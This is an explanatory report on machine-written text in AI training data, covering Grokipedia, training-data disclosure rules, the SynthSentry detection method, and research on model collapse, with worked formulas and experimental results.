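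Developers generate far more synthetic text for training than Grokipedia could supply. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that synthetic data makes up about 13% of the smaller model's training mix, drawn from a pool of about 4.4 trillion generated tokens. That is nearly 150 times Grokipedia's estimated 30 billion tokens. Some of the pool is code and worked problems rather than reference prose. Still, developers probably added most of the machine-written text in a current training set deliberately.

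Rephrasing can make a badly formatted page readable and give a model in training several ways of expressing the same fact. But a model that rewrites a page from its text alone cannot check whether the page is accurate. It can restate a false claim from a forum post in the style of an encyclopedia, removing the spelling mistakes and hesitations that might have led a quality filter to discard the post.

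Some developers limit the risk. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes giving synthetic translations and rewrites less weight and leaving them out of the highest-quality text saved for the end of training. The developers can do this because they know which documents they generated. A Grokipedia entry collected by a web crawl isn't labeled as machine-written, so it would count as ordinary web text.

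### Has xAI trained Grok on Grokipedia?

In June 2025, Musk announced a plan for Grok to rewrite human knowledge, adding "Then retrain on that", according to The Hans India's *Elon Musk Vows to “Rewrite Human Knowledge” Using Grok AI*. Grokipedia looks like a start on that rewriting.

xAI doesn't appear to have said that it carried out the retraining. Grokipedia would also be far too small to replace Grok's training data. Grok 4.5 trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, so 30 billion would be less than 0.3% of the total. xAI could still give the encyclopedia extra weight or use it late in training, when a small amount of text can have more influence.

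EU rules require developers to publish a summary of their training data. Neither version of the summary for Grok 4.5 mentions Grokipedia, but the descriptions are broad enough to cover it. The first version, xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), from July, mentions "internally generated data" and synthetic data from Grok. The August revision, SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), issued under the company's new name, adds that Grok 4.3 was among the models that produced this data, and that some of it fills gaps in subjects, languages and formats where specialised text is scarce. The company's crawler collected web pages from January 2024 to June 2026, a period that includes Grokipedia's first eight months.

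The official template should have settled the matter, at least for text that the crawler collected, because it calls for the top 10% of all domains scraped, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. But the July summary lists only types of site, such as patent databases and community sites, and the August one names only one website, X. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, a review of the summaries published so far, found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawls.

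xAI has also resisted disclosure in the United States. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gave it zero for disclosing its public datasets and zero for disclosing its crawling. California has required developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data since January 2026, and xAI sued to block the law. It argues that the law takes trade secrets and compels speech, as Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains. Tech Policy Press adds that the company told the district court that consumers don't care about training data.

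Outsiders could look for indirect evidence that a new model trained on Grokipedia by turning off web search and asking about the site's distinctive mistakes, such as Adair's award from Manhattan College. If the model repeated many mistakes that appear nowhere else, it very likely trained on Grokipedia or on text copied from it. A model that answered correctly might still have trained on the site, since models often don't learn an obscure fact from one mention.

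### Halupedia and deliberate pollution

Bartłomiej Strama and Tomasz Mamala started Halupedia, an encyclopedia of hallucinations, as a way to pollute training data. It contains invented histories, fake scholars and fake citations. There is no public evidence that any developer has trained on it.

Halupedia's prose would pass many of FineWeb's rules, and the classifier might well rate an invented history as educational. Other factors make the plan less likely to work. The site got a good deal of press coverage within days, so developers know its address and can block it. A crawler collects only the articles that visitors have already created by opening them, unless its own requests also create new ones. Crawlers also commonly limit how many pages they take from one site.

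Grokipedia's mistakes could do more harm than Halupedia's, even though nobody intended them, because they concern real people and places that users ask about. A model would repeat an entry about an imaginary war only if somebody asked about that war.

### How much of the web is machine-written

Estimates of AI text on the web range from a few per cent to about three quarters, mostly because researchers count different things. Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 24% for August 2026 covers web pages in general and includes AI-edited text. Two marketing firms looked only at new material. Ahrefs found some AI text in 74% of 900,000 pages created in April 2025, but classed only 2.5% as entirely AI-written. Graphite estimated that by late 2024, about half of newly published English-language articles were mainly AI-written.

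These figures can all be roughly right. A page that someone polished with a chatbot counts towards the 74% but not the 2.5%, and most pages on the web are older than ChatGPT. All the figures depend on detectors, whose mistakes affect the totals.

The share of AI text in a training set may differ from the share on the web, because filters remove the great majority of pages and may remove human and machine text at different rates. Filters often reject spam sites full of AI text, but they may rate a well-organised AI-written explainer above a person's rambling blog post. Developers would have to run an AI-text detector before and after filtering to find out which effect is larger.

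### Detecting machine-written text before training

Some quality filters keep the kind of text that some AI detectors flag. CC-100's filter kept text that a language model found predictable, on the theory that such text is well written. Detectors such as Binoculars treat predictability as a sign that a machine wrote the text. A developer who uses both may get conflicting results, particularly on encyclopedic prose, because its style is regular even when people write it.

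Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose screening a whole collection of documents instead of judging them one at a time, so that mistakes about individual documents partly cancel out. Their method measures three things:

- how varied the vocabulary is, since model-written text tends to reuse words;
- how many rare phrases there are, since models produce fewer of them;
- how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is, since they tend to agree more about machine-written text.

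It compares the results with a sample of text from before chatbots became common. With f for the three measurements, μ for their averages in the older text and Σ for a table of how they vary together, the score is

s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

For a single measurement, this is the distance from the average in standard deviations. If vocabulary variety averages 0.60 in the older text with a standard deviation of 0.02, a collection at 0.54 scores 3. With several measurements, Σ avoids double-counting those that usually rise and fall together.

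The developer then chooses a cut-off. Myakala and colleagues set one that should have wrongly flagged 5% of clean documents, but it flagged 21.1% of the clean encyclopedic ones because they had derived it from only 15 documents. When they used a separate set of 100 documents to choose the cut-off, the rate fell to 4.4%, and ranged from 4.4% to 6.7% across all six kinds of text. But the encyclopedic samples came from templates, so the test doesn't show how often the method would flag real encyclopedia articles.

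The method's ability to detect machine-written text is also uncertain. When it compared a machine-written document with a clean one, it scored the machine-written one higher 81% to 97% of the time, depending on which model had written it. Each test used only 12 documents of each kind, and the largest of the four models had 135 million parameters, far fewer than a current chatbot. In another test, on crude repetitive text, vocabulary variety alone tracked the amount of contamination slightly better than the combined score. Myakala and colleagues expect the other two measurements to matter more for fluent text, but they haven't yet compared the method with existing detectors such as Binoculars.

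Computing time is a further obstacle. Running the three models on one processor core took between 3,674 and 7,047 hours per billion tokens, so a 15-trillion-token set would need at least 55 million hours. Using the models only on borderline cases saved about 62% of the time. Graphics processors should save much more, but Myakala and colleagues had none to test this with.

When machine-written text is rare, much of what even a good detector flags is human writing. Suppose a detector catches 80% of machine-written documents and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. If 24% of a collection is machine-written, 83% of the flagged documents are machine-written. If the collection is only 4.4% machine-written, which is the lower bound for new Wikipedia articles in 2024, that share falls to 42%, and deleting everything flagged would remove more human articles than machine-written ones.

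Deleting too much training text can also leave a model knowing less. Myakala and colleagues mixed statements of eight invented facts into a small text collection that was 70% machine-written or repetitive filler, then trained a model on what remained after removing the most suspicious parts. The model recalled all or nearly all of the facts when they removed nothing. When they removed three quarters of the collection, they also lost some of the statements, and recall fell to 75% in one version of the test and 62.5% in the other.

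Even a perfect detector would only establish whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Filtering with it would discard LLMpedia's accurate articles along with the inaccurate ones, and would keep the "Brazilian aardvark", which a person made up. Developers can identify Grokipedia's own pages by their web address, without a detector. Detection is useful mainly for newspaper articles and blog posts that repeat a Grokipedia claim without citing it, but it would miss any that a person wrote.

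## Model collapse: what is lost when models train on model output

Model collapse is the damage that can build up over several generations of training on model-written text. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, Nature, 2024) describes a degenerative process in which each generation's output pollutes the training set of the next.

Researchers distinguish an early stage of model collapse from a late one. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare content, the tails of the data. An encyclopedia at this stage might keep a good article on Paris but lose the facts about a village in Burgundy. In late collapse, the output narrows until it bears little resemblance to the original data, and even the article on Paris would read like an article on any city.

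### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues attribute the damage to three kinds of error that compound from one generation of models to the next. They consider the main one to be statistical approximation error, which occurs because a training set is finite and may not include a rare fact. An infinite sample would remove this error.

Functional expressivity error occurs when a model can't represent the data, however much of it there is. Suppose the data have two separate peaks and the model can only fit one bell curve. The best fit may be centred in the valley between the peaks, where there are hardly any real examples.

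Functional approximation error comes from limitations of the training procedure, such as a bias in how it adjusts the weights or a badly chosen objective. It would remain even with unlimited data and a model that could represent it perfectly.

A more powerful model may help by correcting for the noise in a sample, or it may learn the noise more faithfully and pass it on.

The outcome also depends on where each generation's data come from. The Nature paper describes the mix as

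next data = α × new model's output + β × previous data + γ × original data

where the three shares add up to 1. Its mathematical examples set β and γ to zero, so every document comes from the newest model. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025), in *Author Correction*, fixed a misprint in that condition and changed nothing else.

### A fact found in one document

Suppose that one document in 10,000 gives the year a small bridge opened. A model that has learned the collection perfectly will include this fact in one of every 10,000 documents it writes, on average. A developer then has it write 10,000 documents and trains the next model on those alone. Each document has a 1 − 1/10,000 chance of not mentioning the year, so the chance that none does is

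(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

The fact may also turn up two or three times by luck, and its average frequency doesn't change at any step. But it can still disappear later, and once it does, it can't come back, so losses accumulate.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how fast this happens. If a fact starts in λ documents, its chance of surviving k rounds is approximately

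1 − e^(−λ × g_k)

where g_1 is 1 and each later value is 1 − e^(−g), with g the value before it. For a collection of 10,000 documents, the formula gives these chances of survival.

| Documents with the fact at the start | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 27% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99% | 96% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 86% |

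The time it takes to forget something is roughly proportional to how often it appeared in the original data. Suresh and colleagues tested their formula on Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using simple models that count short sequences of words. Each generation produced a million tokens, and the share of the vocabulary that survived stayed close to the formula's predictions.

If models train on model output for long enough with no fresh data, they must end up producing a single document repeated forever. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) similarly proves, for a simple statistical language model, that training only on synthetic data always leads to collapse. It covers only the error from finite samples, not the other two sources of error.

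Total collapse may be extremely far off. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, estimate that with as much text as the public web holds, developers could train trillions of models before approaching it. But individual facts can be lost much sooner. In the same mathematical model, the year the bridge opened has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round.

Real language models don't reproduce documents at exactly their original frequencies. They often fail to learn a fact that appears only once in their training data, which speeds up the loss. They can sometimes infer a missing fact from others, which a model that only counts documents cannot do.

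### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

Collapse can also happen to a continuous quantity. For example, the first model might be a bell curve with variance σ², a measure of its spread. Each later curve is fitted to M samples drawn from the one before it.

Maximum likelihood, a standard way of fitting, chooses the curve that makes the samples most probable. Its estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. This is slightly too low on average, because the samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. The expected variance shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/M each time, so after k generations it is

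σ² × (1 − 1/M)^k

With M = 100, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 generations.

The unbiased estimator divides by M − 1 instead of M, which keeps the expected variance at σ² in every generation. But the variance in each individual run still shrinks towards zero with probability 1, as the Nature paper proves using this estimator.

The average variance across runs can stay constant while most runs lose variance. Suppose the variance is multiplied each generation by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average factor is 1, but a run that gets one of each ends up with 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its original variance. Over many generations most runs shrink, and a few that grow very large keep the average up. Correcting the estimator therefore slows the collapse but doesn't prevent it. In the bell-curve example with M = 100, the median run has about 36% of its variance left after 100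 generations under the unbiased estimator, compared with about 13% under maximum likelihood.

Larger samples delay collapse roughly in proportion to their size. With 100 samples per generation, a bound that Suresh and colleagues derive implies that at least 95% of runs have lost nine tenths of their standard deviation after about 2,100 generations. With a million samples per generation, the same bound gives about 21 million generations.

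The curve's centre also moves, since each new mean misses the old one by a small random amount. Under the unbiased estimator, which divides by M − 1, the expected squared distance from the original centre is kσ²/M, which grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this drift, not the loss of tails, makes the Nature paper's measure of average error grow without limit. Under maximum likelihood, which divides by M, the steps shrink along with the variance, and the expected squared drift never exceeds σ². Whether the average error diverges in this simple example therefore depends on which divisor is used.

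### The language-model experiment in Nature

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model. Their result shaped much of the public discussion but is now mainly of historical interest. They took OPT-125m, a pretrained Meta model with 125 million parameters, which was small even then, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on Wikitext-2.

The fine-tuned model then wrote the next 64 tokens after each 64-token block of the training text, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next model trained on that dataset and wrote another, and so on for up to nine generations. The researchers repeated each experiment five times with different random seeds.

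The researchers measured perplexity on the original test text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of a model's average error per token, so lower is better. It rose from about 20 to 28 over the generations, so the typical probability the model gave to the correct token fell from about 5% to 3.6%. The starting point isn't entirely clear, because the paper elsewhere gives a mean perplexity of 34 for the model trained on real text. Perplexity was 115 before any fine-tuning, so even the later generations had learned a good deal about the task.

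The sample outputs are more striking than the averages. Given a passage on medieval church towers, the original fine-tuned model continued it with text about revival architecture, but misdated an 18th-century church to the late 19th century. The fifth generation produced a list of languages. The ninth wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

Later generations of the model generated more text to which the original model would have assigned a very high probability, as well as some that it would never have produced. To check whether repeated phrases were the cause, the researchers penalised repetition, but this made the later models worse and doubled their perplexity compared with the original.

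In another run, the researchers included a random 10% of the original data in each generation, and performance fell only slightly. They also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the human text may not fully explain the result.

The set-up also encouraged narrow output because the models generated text with beam search, which keeps several promising continuations and looks for the most probable one. This tends to discard unusual wording even if the model has learned it. The experiment shows that repeated fine-tuning on such text can damage a small model. It doesn't show how fast a large model would deteriorate if its developers pretrained it on a filtered web that still contained most of the old human text.

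### How collapse could bend scaling laws

Developers rely on scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls as its training data grows. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, argue that synthetic data can break this pattern, so that a model stops improving with more data well before it starts writing nonsense.

The theory assumes that the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to 1/i^β, a pattern called Zipf's law. An item could be a word, a skill or a fact. In the simplest version, the learner remembers every item it has seen and fails on all the others. Its error after training on T human examples is proportional to T^(−(1−1/β)). With β = 1.5 this is T^(−1/3), so eight times as much data halves the error.

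Now suppose that the training text comes from a model that never produces anything rarer than its k-th most common item. The model may have missed the rare items in its own training sample. Its operators may also have told it to discard unlikely tokens, a common setting that makes text more coherent. The error becomes approximately

T^(−(1−1/β)) + k^(−(β−1))

More data reduces the T term but not the k term. With β = 1.5 and k = 10,000, and ignoring constant factors, the k term is 1%. The T term also reaches 1% at a million examples, after which more text from the same model hardly helps. If each generation learns only from the one before, each round adds roughly the same amount to the error that more data can't remove.

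Dohmatob and colleagues tested the idea on Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using about 2.2 million passages from Wikitext-103, a larger collection of Wikipedia text. The model was given the first 96 tokens of each 128-token passage and generated the last 32, and the next model trained on those 32. The first machine-written dataset was still useful for training, though less so than the original, and the second was much less useful.

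Adding back a random 2% of the original text greatly reduced the damage. In the theory, any fixed share of human data eventually makes the error fall again, though in the case above a 2% share would need about 50 million examples. This result strictly holds only if every question has one right answer. The recovery is weaker with ordinary text, where many continuations are possible.

The theory also affects which human articles can restore a model's coverage of rare subjects. If a model covers the 10,000 most common subjects, buying human articles on subjects from rank 20,000 onwards leaves the 10,000 subjects in between uncovered. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that, in the limit of very large collections, starting too far beyond the last subject the model covers does not improve how the error scales.

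### Can 1% of synthetic data cause collapse?

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the claim that a training set with as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. It proves this for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The real and synthetic data follow different weights. The model is fitted to both without distinguishing them, so its weights end up somewhere in between.

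If there are many more examples than weights, the test error is approximately

σ² × d/n + p² × c²

Here d is the number of weights, n the number of examples, σ² the noise in the data, p the synthetic share, and c² a measure of how far the synthetic data differ from the real data. The noise term shrinks as n grows but the other term doesn't, so the error eventually stops falling unless p falls towards zero. Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse.

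The floor can be very low because it is proportional to p², the square of the synthetic share. At a share of 1%, it is 0.0001 times what it would be with synthetic data alone. If σ² and c² are both 1, the floor equals the error from noise when there are 10,000 training examples per weight. At a share of 10%, this happens at 100 examples per weight. The claim that 1% synthetic data "causes collapse" is therefore true in the paper's sense, but badly misleading if it suggests that the model becomes useless.

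"Synthetic" here means any data that differ systematically from the test data, so biased human writing would count and a perfect machine-written copy would do no harm. The proof also assumes that all the synthetic data share the same error, which repetition reinforces. If several models made unrelated mistakes, some might cancel out.

The theory predicts that poor synthetic data can harm larger models more, although the harm may lessen for very large models once they have more parameters than training examples. To test this on language, Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2-small, which has 124 million parameters, on simple children's stories mixed with its own imitations. Moderate amounts of imitation slowed the improvement from extra data. They expect the improvement would eventually stop, but the experiment didn't reach that point. The "real" stories were also written by a model, Mixtral,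 so the experiment compared text from two models.

### Predicting the loss of rare content

A developer might want to know in advance whether a particular kind of rare content will survive. Running the whole cycle hundreds of times for every possible mix of data would be expensive. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, found a cheaper way to estimate the risk. They combine two things:

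- the exact probabilities of getting each possible number of rare examples in the next training set, and
- measurements of what a model produces after one round of training on a set with that many.

The researchers repeated the calculation to forecast the chance that the most typical examples of a rare category would fall below half their original share after six generations. They used training sets of 128 examples, which mixed fresh real data with the previous model's output, sometimes with added noise.

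For nine of the ten kinds of model tested on two-dimensional data, the forecasts were wrong by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. In one setting, the predicted risk was 25.6% and the observed risk was 26.4%. For the tenth kind, the average error was 16.4 points, because the model's behaviour kept changing from round to round in a way that one round of training couldn't reveal.

Counting the images in a rare category can miss what has been lost, as a test on small images of clothing shows. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Noise had pushed other images into the category and scattered the real bags away from its centre.

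An encyclopedia could deteriorate in the same way, keeping as many articles about villages but losing the details that distinguish one village from another. Zhang and colleagues haven't tested their method on text, though. The method also requires someone to define the rare category first, so it can't yet identify the facts in an encyclopedia that are most likely to disappear.

### Eight meanings of one term

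*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) defines model collapse as falling performance when models train on increasing amounts of AI-generated data. The studies it reviews measure different effects, including shrinking distribution tails, vanishing variance, altered scaling laws, and images that no longer match their captions.

*Strong Model Collapse* proves a floor on test error, but the review's table summarises it as a regime of nearly deterministic output or very simple internal structure. The review also states that a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and that collapse is generally considered irreversible. A reader could easily conclude that 1% synthetic text permanently ruins a model, which neither the regression proof nor the Nature experiment shows.

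Schaeffer and colleagues had already examined 28 papers and found eight definitions, some of which conflict.

| Type of collapse | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic rise in error | Performance on real data gets much worse, quickly |
| Any rise in error | The model does even slightly worse than with real data alone |
| Diverging error | Error grows without limit over the generations |
| Vanishing variance | Output converges on a single point |
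| Changed scaling law | Extra data no longer improves the model at the expected rate |
| Lost or merged modes | Distinct groups in the data disappear or blur together |
| Lost tails | Rare content disappears |
| Hallucinated data | Models produce things the original data would never contain |

Researchers can agree on a result and still disagree about whether it is collapse. In an experiment on generated faces by Alemohammad and colleagues, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues later cited the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

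The Nature experiment is just as ambiguous. Schaeffer and colleagues examined the 2023 version of the Nature paper, in which perplexity rose, fell a little and then settled 12.5% to 50% above its starting level. They don't think this counts as diverging error, lost tails or merged modes, but it does count as hallucinated data, since later models wrote text the original would never have produced.

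Some of the disagreement is about whether to judge collapse by averages across training runs. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that developers care about the one run they can afford, so collapse should mean that a run will almost certainly end up far from the truth. The bell curve with the unbiased estimator collapses by this definition, even though it doesn't when judged by average variance. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, study a newer variant, in which machine-written labels lead researchers to discard relevant variables before fitting a model.

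Specifying the type of damage resolves much of the dispute. Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in error, mainly because developers add synthetic data to human text instead of replacing it. They do expect models to lose some rare content, but say nobody knows how much or how quickly. They also leave open whether scaling laws will change. Their forecast rests on a judgement about which experiments are most realistic, and they acknowledge that others may weigh the evidence differently.

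### Why obscure subjects are most exposed

Reference works contain an unusual amount of the rarely documented information that early collapse threatens. A village school's founding, for example, may be described only in one paragraph of a local history and one encyclopedia entry that cites it. A model has many more chances to learn the main facts about the attack on the US Capitol, which thousands of pages describe.

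Copies of that entry offer less protection than their number suggests. If a hundred websites reproduce it word for word, a developer's duplicate filter may leave only one. Several independently written accounts are more likely to survive. So is a false claim that many pages repeat in different words, which means collapse can't be relied on to remove errors.

An AI encyclopedia doesn't cover subjects in proportion to their fame, which should help reduce the loss. LLMpedia, for example, has one article per subject, whether a president or a minor engineer, so training on it would give obscure subjects far more weight than training on a random sample of the web. But a model writing from memory can't restore a detail it never learned, and it may invent one instead.

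Obscure people who share a name with someone better known are also at risk. Grokipedia's merger of the two Bill Adairs resembles the blurring of modes in the table, but it isn't evidence of collapse, because a model can make that mistake without repeated training on model output.

In a small language such as Greenlandic, even ordinary grammatical forms may be rare enough for a model to lose them.

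An average score would barely show this loss. Developers could look for it by choosing facts that appear in one, ten or a hundred independent documents, then asking successive models about them with web search turned off. They would also need a comparison model trained without the synthetic text, since a new model may differ from the old one in many other ways. If only the answers about single-document facts got worse, that would be early collapse, even if the model's overall score had gone up.

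## When training on model output does not cause collapse

In most of the experiments and proofs in which models collapse, the old training data is thrown away after each generation. In practice, developers keep their old text and add to it, and they can also discard model output that fails a check. Either practice can prevent much of the damage, but only under conditions that reference text often doesn't meet.

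### Replacement and accumulation

Each new model can be trained only on the newest synthetic data (replacement) or on the original data plus everything earlier models have produced (accumulation). Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two using linear regression with d weights. The first model learns the weights from T real examples, whose answers contain random noise of variance σ². It then predicts new answers for the same inputs, the researchers add fresh noise to those answers, and the next model learns from the result.

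Dohmatob and colleagues had already proved that under replacement the expected test error of the nth model is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that under accumulation it is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

At generation i, the newest batch makes up 1/i of the data, so its noise moves the weights only 1/i as far as it would alone. Test error is a squared distance, so the batch adds 1/i² of the first model's error. Over infinitely many generations, these fractions sum to π²/6, or about 1.645, so the error never reaches 1.645 times that of the first model.

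The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's error. Its last column covers a compromise in which all the data are synthetic but the dataset grows as fast as it does under accumulation.

| Generation | Replacement | Accumulation | Replacement with growing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 | 2.28 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.60 | 3.60 |

Larger synthetic datasets slow the rise in error but don't stop it. The error in the last column grows with the logarithm of n, so it has no upper limit.

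The theorem shows that the damage from synthetic data is limited, but the data still doesn't help. A model trained only on the original examples would stay at 1, so a developer who could identify the synthetic batches would do better to leave them out. This proof and the one in *Strong Model Collapse* can both be correct because they assume different kinds of error. The noise in this example has no preferred direction, so errors from different generations partly cancel. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the synthetic examples share a systematic error that averaging can't remove.

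### A test on children's stories

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also pretrained small language models on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. Each generation was a new model trained from scratch, which then wrote a dataset as large as the original. The table shows the error per token on real test stories.

| Model | First generation | Fourth, accumulation | Fourth, replacement |
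|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

By the tenth generation of replacement, the smallest model's error had reached 2.91, and the typical probability it gave to the correct token had fallen from 16% to about 5%. When the models were set to favour likely words more strongly, the error reached 5.82 by the fourth generation under replacement, but only 1.75 under accumulation.

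The improvement under accumulation is probably due mostly to longer training, since the fourth model was trained on four times as much text as the first. Another run, with a fifth of the stories, supports this. One pass over the real text gave an error of 2.56, and accumulating for four generations reduced it to 2.28. Three passes over the real stories alone reduced it to 1.99, with less training. Repeating the original text worked better than adding imitations of it, at least when the imitations came from such a weak model.

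GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment contained no human writing. The stories also use a kindergarten vocabulary and contain few facts about the world, so a model could keep a low error on them for many generations while forgetting facts such as the opening dates of bridges in Burgundy.

A test on photographs of faces came closer to measuring the loss of detail. Under accumulation, the error rose slowly. The generated faces still varied in major features but no longer seemed to include glasses or accessories, although the model could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph of someone wearing them. A language model might similarly stop mentioning obscure subjects unprompted while still being able to write about them when asked.

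### When the training budget is fixed

In the accumulation theorem, the twentieth model trains on twenty times as much data as the first. Developers have expanded their training sets quickly. Meta's grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama to 15 trillion for Llama 3. But computing budgets limit how long this growth can continue.

In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and Dey let real and synthetic data accumulate but trained each generation on a random sample of the same size. Test performance worsened gradually rather than explosively. Schaeffer and colleagues write that the error in this set-up appears to level off, but note that nobody had proved that it must.

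A fixed budget is a particular problem for rare facts. Suppose the pool contains one batch of human text and nine equally large batches of model output, and the budget covers one batch. Each human document has a one in ten chance of being selected. If only one document gives the year a bridge opened, that document will probably be left out of the next model's training data, even though it is still in the archive. Developers can avoid this by giving human text more weight, if they can identify it.

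### Conditions for stability

Keeping the real data doesn't always prevent collapse. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extended the π²/6 bound to a large family of standard statistical models. The result holds for a fixed number of generations as the batches grow without limit, so it doesn't cover cases where the share of real data shrinks towards zero.

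In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) proved a limit on the error of models trained on accumulated data. Each model uses the settings that make all the accumulated data most probable. With n examples in each batch, the distance between those settings and the true ones stays below a constant times 1/√n, regardless of the number of generations. Longer sequences of generations require larger batches, but the required size grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of generations.

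The guarantee also holds with high probability for a single run. It therefore answers *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, which objects to judging collapse by averages.

The proof needs several conditions:

- a small change in a model's settings changes the probabilities it assigns only slightly;
- the data contain enough information to tell neighbouring settings apart;
- the same outputs are possible under every setting;
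- some setting reproduces the real data exactly.

Barzilai and Shamir think neural networks mostly satisfy the technical conditions, at least approximately. The last condition is harder to accept for language, because no model reproduces human writing exactly. The theorem therefore covers the error from finite samples but not the error from a model that can't represent the data.

They also constructed cases in which models collapse quickly even though all the real data is kept. In one, the real values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first model fits them almost perfectly but assigns a tiny probability to values between 2 and 3. In about one run in five, the batch it generates includes such a value. The second model can then make that stray value extremely probable by putting a narrow spike on it, but the settings that create the spike distort the rest of its probability curve.

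In another construction, the number of generations before collapse can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the logarithm of n. For a trillion training examples, that is about 3.3, ignoring constant factors. Barzilai and Shamir call their constructions artificial and doubt that collapse this fast could happen without such abrupt jumps. The constructions still disprove the claim that accumulation always prevents collapse.

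### A wrong answer that outvotes the right one

Ordinary training can also fail when new human data keep arriving. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that receives a new batch of labelled examples each round. A share α of the labels comes from its own previous model and the rest are correct, but the learner can't distinguish them. It uses the standard method of choosing the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on all the data so far.

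Suppose the question of whether a small bridge opened before 1900 comes up, on average, about once per batch. There is a 37% chance that the first batch doesn't mention the bridge, in which case the first model has to guess. If it guesses wrong, its answer appears in later batches as if it were evidence. Later models repeat that answer as long as wrong labels for the bridge outnumber correct ones.

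The correct labels eventually catch up with the wrong ones if α is at most one half, but they may never do so if α is higher. In that case, the number of wrong labels minus the number of correct ones behaves like a random walk that drifts upwards, and the chance that it never returns to zero is 2α − 1. With 75% model labels, a wrong first guess therefore has at least an even chance of becoming permanent. This would barely change average accuracy, because the question about the bridge is one of many.

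The same threshold applies to numerical estimates. When a learner estimates an average from all the data so far, its squared error falls in proportion to 1/t over t rounds if at most half the data are synthetic. If 75% are synthetic, it falls only in proportion to 1/√t. Ignoring constant factors, after 100 rounds about 10% of the starting squared error remains at 75% synthetic data, compared with about 1% at half or less.

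Amin and colleagues also found methods that work at any share of model output below 100%. One compares each label with the answer the previous model would have given. If they differ, the label must have come from the correct source, so the method learns from those labels. This wouldn't transfer easily to the web, where a page that contradicts the previous model could be a person's mistake or another model's output.

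### Several models and a supply of fresh data

Most of this theory covers a single model that learns from its own output, but a real training set may contain text from many models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents the models as a network, with an arrow from each source of data to each model that learns from it. It counts a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would be after training on the same amount of real data.

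What matters is whether a model takes data from any other model that has no path back to a stable source. A stable source can be a supply of real data, or a model trained once on real data and then left unchanged. Consider four models:

- Anna's model trains on an archive of human text.
- Ben's model trains only on the output of Anna's.
- Carla's model trains only on its own output.
- David's model trains on the archive and on the output of Carla's.

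Anna's and Ben's models remain stable, although Ben's is never trained on human-written text. Carla's model collapses. David's does too, because the archive doesn't cancel the growing errors his model picks up from Carla's. The proofs cover linear regression and, for very large samples, a broad class of statistical methods. They suggest that a developer should ask how much of a dataset is synthetic and also what the model that generated the synthetic part was trained on.

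The supply of fresh data also determines how long old errors last. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) analyses this for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. If a share α of each generation's training data is fresh, an error made m generations ago shrinks to (1 − α)^(2m) of its original size. If every generation adds an error of the same size, the total approaches 1/(1 − (1 − α)²) times that size.

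| Share of fresh data | Remaining after one generation | After five generations | Long-run total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 35% | 5.3 |
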